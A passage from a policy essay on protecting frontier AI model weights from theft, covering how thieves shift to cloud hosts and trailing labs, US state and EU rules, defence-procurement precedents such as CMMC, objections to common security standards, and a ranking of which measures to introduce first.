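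Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats, but the forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allowed. Anthropic's June proposal includes a channel for large developers to report distillation to the government and to one another. That channel would also have to include resellers and the cloud platforms that offer several labs' models. Even then, distillers could replace banned accounts or buy transcripts, so sharing information would probably do more to slow them than to stop them.

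Chip designs need little extra protection against displaced theft unless labs come to rely on confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights secret. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among all AI security priorities, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. If labs adopt confidential computing, a sensible rule would require the chip vendor to meet the same security level as is required for the most dangerous weights its chips protect. The rule would cover the designs, the firmware (the software built into the chip) and the keys that prove the firmware is genuine. The vendor would pay for this protection, but a mistake in the design could still expose every model that relies on it at once.

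Incident reporting helps only if a warning reaches the next target before the thief does, since it doesn't make anything harder to steal. It costs little compared with rebuilding a data centre. The same experts ranked sharing information, including about incidents, second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Reports of failed attempts would be especially useful because they would warn other targets and because researchers can't measure displacement without them. The Forum's director warned, however, that too many reports could make the important ones hard to spot, so a rule might cover only attempts that got past a lab's outer defences.

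### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft by insiders and outsiders, but the law does not set a minimum level of security. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company that promised and delivered SL2 would apparently comply, no matter how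 dangerous its model was.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same requirements. It adds an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. It also adds penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small for a company with billions in revenue.

Neither law puts these duties on cloud hosts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host or use other developers' models are not "frontier developers" under New York's law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, but that does not require them to describe how they protect their customers' models.

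The laws' thresholds also miss some capable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thought the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. If so, the laws cover Anthropic but require its framework to apply only to the models above the threshold.

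More efficient training methods will make this problem worse. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ calculations to train now will take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027. The law may therefore cover many more models while still missing dangerous ones below the threshold.

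California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and they directed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is too slow and that a federal agency should be able to set minimum safety measures itself.

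New York's law, like California's, also requires a theft of weights to be reported only if it results in death or injury. New York's original bill covered any theft that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Anthropic's June proposal would make every theft of a covered model's weights reportable.

Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York to file a required report. The state agencies may pass it to other parts of government, but neither law requires them to warn other labs, even though distillers have changed targets within a day. The agencies will publish anonymised summaries once a year, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

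The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Auditors who see unredacted security plans could become targets. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed lets developers forbid auditors to copy documents or take them off the premises, but does not require this restriction.

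The auditors will mainly check whether a company keeps its promises, not whether the promises are good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors also judge a company against industry best practice. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper also warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change.

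The European Union's security requirements are the strongest now in force. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no minimum revenue. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code requires adequate protection of models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, and covers insider risks.

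The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, which makes sense because nobody needs to steal such a model. Serious security breaches must be reported within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the theft of model weights can count as a serious breach even if nobody is injured.

Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Commission could not begin enforcement until August 2026. Hosts are covered indirectly, because developers must secure the infrastructure their models run on, so much depends on what a developer can get its host to agree to.

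American defence procurement could impose security requirements directly on companies that host AI. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop such requirements for the AI it buys, covering insiders, supply chains and theft. They are meant to build on existing security standards and to apply to contractors that develop, store or host the technology. They would not bind a lab or host that did no business with the Pentagon.

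Three broader proposals were also pending in Congress in early December 2026. According to the publication Transformer, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As Transformer describes them, the proposals mostly concern what a model does rather than who else holds its weights.

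| Rule | Which of the five targets it reaches |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Trailing labs above both thresholds; not hosts, evaluators, chip vendors or former employees |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with audits |
| EU code | Trailing labs with systemic-risk models; hosts indirectly; current staff but not what leavers remember |
| US defence procurement | Labs and hosts with relevant Pentagon contracts; some of their suppliers |
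| Bills before Congress | Mainly labs |

No rule in the table sets one level of protection for every copy of a given model.

### Two baselines that already exist

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the closest precedent for a rule that follows an asset through a supply chain. Since the end of 2017, defence contractors handling certain sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements and require the same of their subcontractors. Contractors vouched for their own compliance, and an inspector general's audit in 2019 found that they applied the requirements inconsistently. That year the Pentagon announced that it would have outsiders check compliance.

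The Pentagon then took six years to put the checks into contracts. It simplified the scheme in 2021 after small companies complained about the cost, and began a three-year rollout in November 2025. It expected roughly 80,000 companies to need certification from an outside assessor, but only a few hundred had it when the rollout began. The Pentagon estimated that assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years, not counting the security measures themselves.

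CMMC covers the right companies because its requirements depend on the information a company holds, so a subcontractor with 50 employees can face the same requirements as Lockheed. But verification came eight years after the requirements, long enough for several generations of AI models. An AI scheme could move faster because it would start with perhaps a few dozen labs and hosts, rather than 80,000 companies. There is no public evidence yet on whether CMMC has reduced theft of defence secrets.

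Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, is much simpler. It requires five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The British government cites data showing that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims.

That large difference probably overstates the effect of certification, because companies that seek it may already take security more seriously. As with the Dutch immobilisers, the comparison also can't separate prevented attacks from displaced ones, because certified companies would make fewer claims even if every blocked criminal had attacked somebody else. The scheme targets common, unsophisticated attacks, roughly the kind that SL1 and SL2 should stop. The result is therefore some evidence that a low baseline would protect trailing labs and data suppliers against ordinary criminals, but almost no evidence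 about whether it would stop spies.

### Objections to common standards

Small labs might not be able to afford a common standard. A rule based on capability would cost little for a lab without a dangerous model, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that levels 1 and 2 of their scale add only a minimal burden. It would be harder for a small lab whose model needs SL4. Exempting that lab would help it but leave thieves a weaker target. Governments could instead pay for part of the protection, or small labs could rent space in a data centre that already met the standard. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, though three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to labs and governments.

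A strict standard could still concentrate the industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the few companies that could build many SL4 data centres, and they compete with some of the labs that would have to rent them. To avoid burdening small developers, Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. However, this exempts a smaller lab with a dangerous model. A better compromise would keep the computing threshold, drop the financial one, and help smaller companies comply. Concentration would also make hardening more effective, because hardening works best with few targets, but each remaining data centre would be more valuable to thieves.

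Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, object to rules that would require them to keep weights secret forever, because such rules would ban their way of working. A baseline can instead require them to protect the weights only until they publish them, as the EU's code does. Whether a government should forbid the release of some models is a separate question, but each release it allows reduces the value of protecting every model that is no better, including other companies' models.

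Foreign labs may ignore the rules. According to Crowell & Moring, the American state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, but a state attorney general would struggle to inspect a data centre in China. This gap matters less for theft by China, the thief that worries American governments most, because China's intelligence services don't need to rob Chinese labs, and those labs publish many of their best models anyway. It would matter more for a well-funded lab in a third country with a strong unpublished model and weak security. Export controls might help there if the United States made good security a condition for buying advanced chips.

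The most serious objection to a sector-wide baseline is that it can give every lab the same flaws. If every lab used the same product to protect its weights, an attacker who found one flaw could break into all of them, as with RSA's login tokens, and would not need to look for a weaker target. Regulators can reduce this risk by specifying which attackers a system has to stop and letting each company choose its own product. Regular attack tests would also reveal flaws that a checklist missed. Some shared risk is unavoidable because most labs depend on the same few chip vendors and cloud hosts. A baseline would have to treat those suppliers as more important than any single lab that relied on them.

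Companies can also meet a standard on paper without becoming more secure, which Brundage and colleagues name as one of the main dangers for AI auditing. The danger is greatest where companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a body to oversee auditors and limiting staff moves between audit firms and labs. These precautions don't guarantee that a certified company is secure, but without verification a baseline would depend on the same voluntary promises as now.

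### Which measures come first

A security baseline that covered labs but not cloud hosts could make displacement worse, so the order in which governments and companies introduce these measures matters. In the earlier example of ten separate thieves, four moved to a trailing lab and one to a cloud host, causing 26 units of displaced harm. If the trailing lab then improved its security and its four thieves moved to the host, the displaced harm would rise to 50 units, because all five would get the leader's model.

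The example of a state that makes five attempts on a host leads to the same conclusion. The table gives expected harm as a share of its level without the leading lab's overhaul. Governments can extend protection to the host, so that each attempt there has a 2 per cent chance of success, or to the trailing lab, so that no theft there succeeds.

| Who is well protected besides the leading lab | Expected harm that remains |
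|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 per cent |
| The trailing lab | 67 per cent |
| The host | 46 per cent |
| Both | 10 per cent |

Protecting the trailing lab removes only 13 points while the host is poorly secured, but 36 points once the host is well secured. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the host is easy to steal from and has the better model.

The first priority is therefore to hold every copy of the leading models to the same security level, starting with the copies at cloud hosts. The second is to apply the same rule to trailing labs' own weights, at least for models clearly better than the best freely available one.

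Controls on staff rank third. A spy service that can't copy the weights is likely to approach people instead, and vetting also protects the hosts from bribery. These controls rank below the first two because they can't prevent most leaks of what staff remember. Security duties for evaluators and data suppliers rank fourth because fewer thieves would get what they wanted there, but the duties are cheap and could close much of that route. The third and fourth could easily swap places for a lab that gave contractors as much access as Anthropic once did.

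Identity checks and shared signs of abuse rank fifth. Distillers are the thieves most clearly known to move to other targets, but they also adapt fastest. Incident reporting ranks sixth if judged only by the thefts it would prevent, and protecting chip designs and firmware ranks last until chips play a larger part in guarding weights. Reporting should still start at once, because it is inexpensive and counts of attempted thefts at labs and hosts would show whether this ranking, which rests on models and analogies, is right.
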